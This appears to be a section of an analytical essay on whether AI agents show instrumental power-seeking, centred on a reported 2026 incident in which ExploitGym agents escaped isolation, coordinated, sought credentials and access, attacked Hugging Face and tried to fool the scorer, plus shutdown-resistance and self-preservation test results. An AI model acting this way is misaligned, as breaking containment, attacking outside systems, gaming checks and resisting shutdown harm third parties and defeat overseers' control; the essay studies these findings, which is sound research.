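In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied roughly 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

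Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents' situation resembles the blocked procedure in Instrumental Choices, but they had far more time and hundreds of other agents to work with. It also shows that an average rate is a poor guide to the worst situations, since models that seek power in a few per cent of ordinary tasks may do so in most cases when nothing else works.

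Several facts support instrumental convergence. The agents had different programs to attack, and nobody told them to look for passwords, wider access or allies, yet they sought all three because they looked useful. Ambiguous instructions explain little, since the agents were allowed to exploit only the specified weakness and recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They also seem to have wanted access only as a means, since the agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack brought it no closer to its target program.

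Other facts suggest a narrower habit. All the agents were working toward a passing score, so they in effect shared one final goal, and about 95% of them were copies of one research model that the investigators call highly persistent. OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, and agents had been using similar message boards during training since May. Earlier training may have taught them to treat requests from other agents as instructions.

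Some agents risked wrecking their own runs to gain information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a survival drive. It is easier to explain as a calculation, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones with little budget left, and so little to lose. But that calculation makes sense only if the agents cared about the group's success as well as their own scores. The investigators report that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

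The incident is strong evidence that current agents will seek access and help that nobody offered them when they cannot otherwise reach a goal, but weak evidence that they would do so for most goals. The investigators could not determine how much of the behaviour the agents had learned, because the terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts.

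### Far more capable systems

If better planners seek more power, the rates should rise as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. In Palisade's test, the most capable models resisted shutdown most. In SurvAIval, however, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 64%, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. These models differ in how their developers trained them as well as in how well they plan, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record in SysAdmin partly because it gave up early on hard tasks.

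The tests are also short. A SurvAIval episode lasts at most 20 turns, and SysAdmin allows 25 turns per task. In the power-seeking theorems, agents favour keeping their options open because they care about the future, so they have little reason to keep them open in a short task. Azarm and colleagues propose testing models over days or weeks. The incident at OpenAI, where some agents ran for days, suggests the extra time could matter.

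A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but they could not detect suspicions that a model did not express. In SurvAIval, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%, so today's models do not seem to behave much better when they know they are being tested, though a model with a reason to hide its goals might.

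Good results also don't rule out rare failures. When a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar situations. The 0.3% limit applies only to situations like the one in the test.

No experiment gives a model a real chance of overpowering humanity, the situation in which Tarsney expects power to attract agents most. The experiments do bear on what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will seek power to some degree. They show that some current models seek power in some situations, and that they often do so less when instructions are clear or when complying requires them to give up less. The experiments provide almost no evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If a model takes another team's computing credits, it has shown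 that it will break a rule for a small gain, but this is weak evidence that it would disempower people for a large one.

Researchers could still test the convergence more directly than these studies did. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested giving a model a goal through training instead of through its instructions, and seeing whether it resists shutdown. Researchers could repeat this with dozens of unrelated goals, including some that shutdown would not affect, and with models of different abilities. If models resisted shutdown for most of the goals it would frustrate but not for the goals it wouldn't affect, and more capable models resisted more, the results would be hard to explain by imitation or ambiguous instructions.
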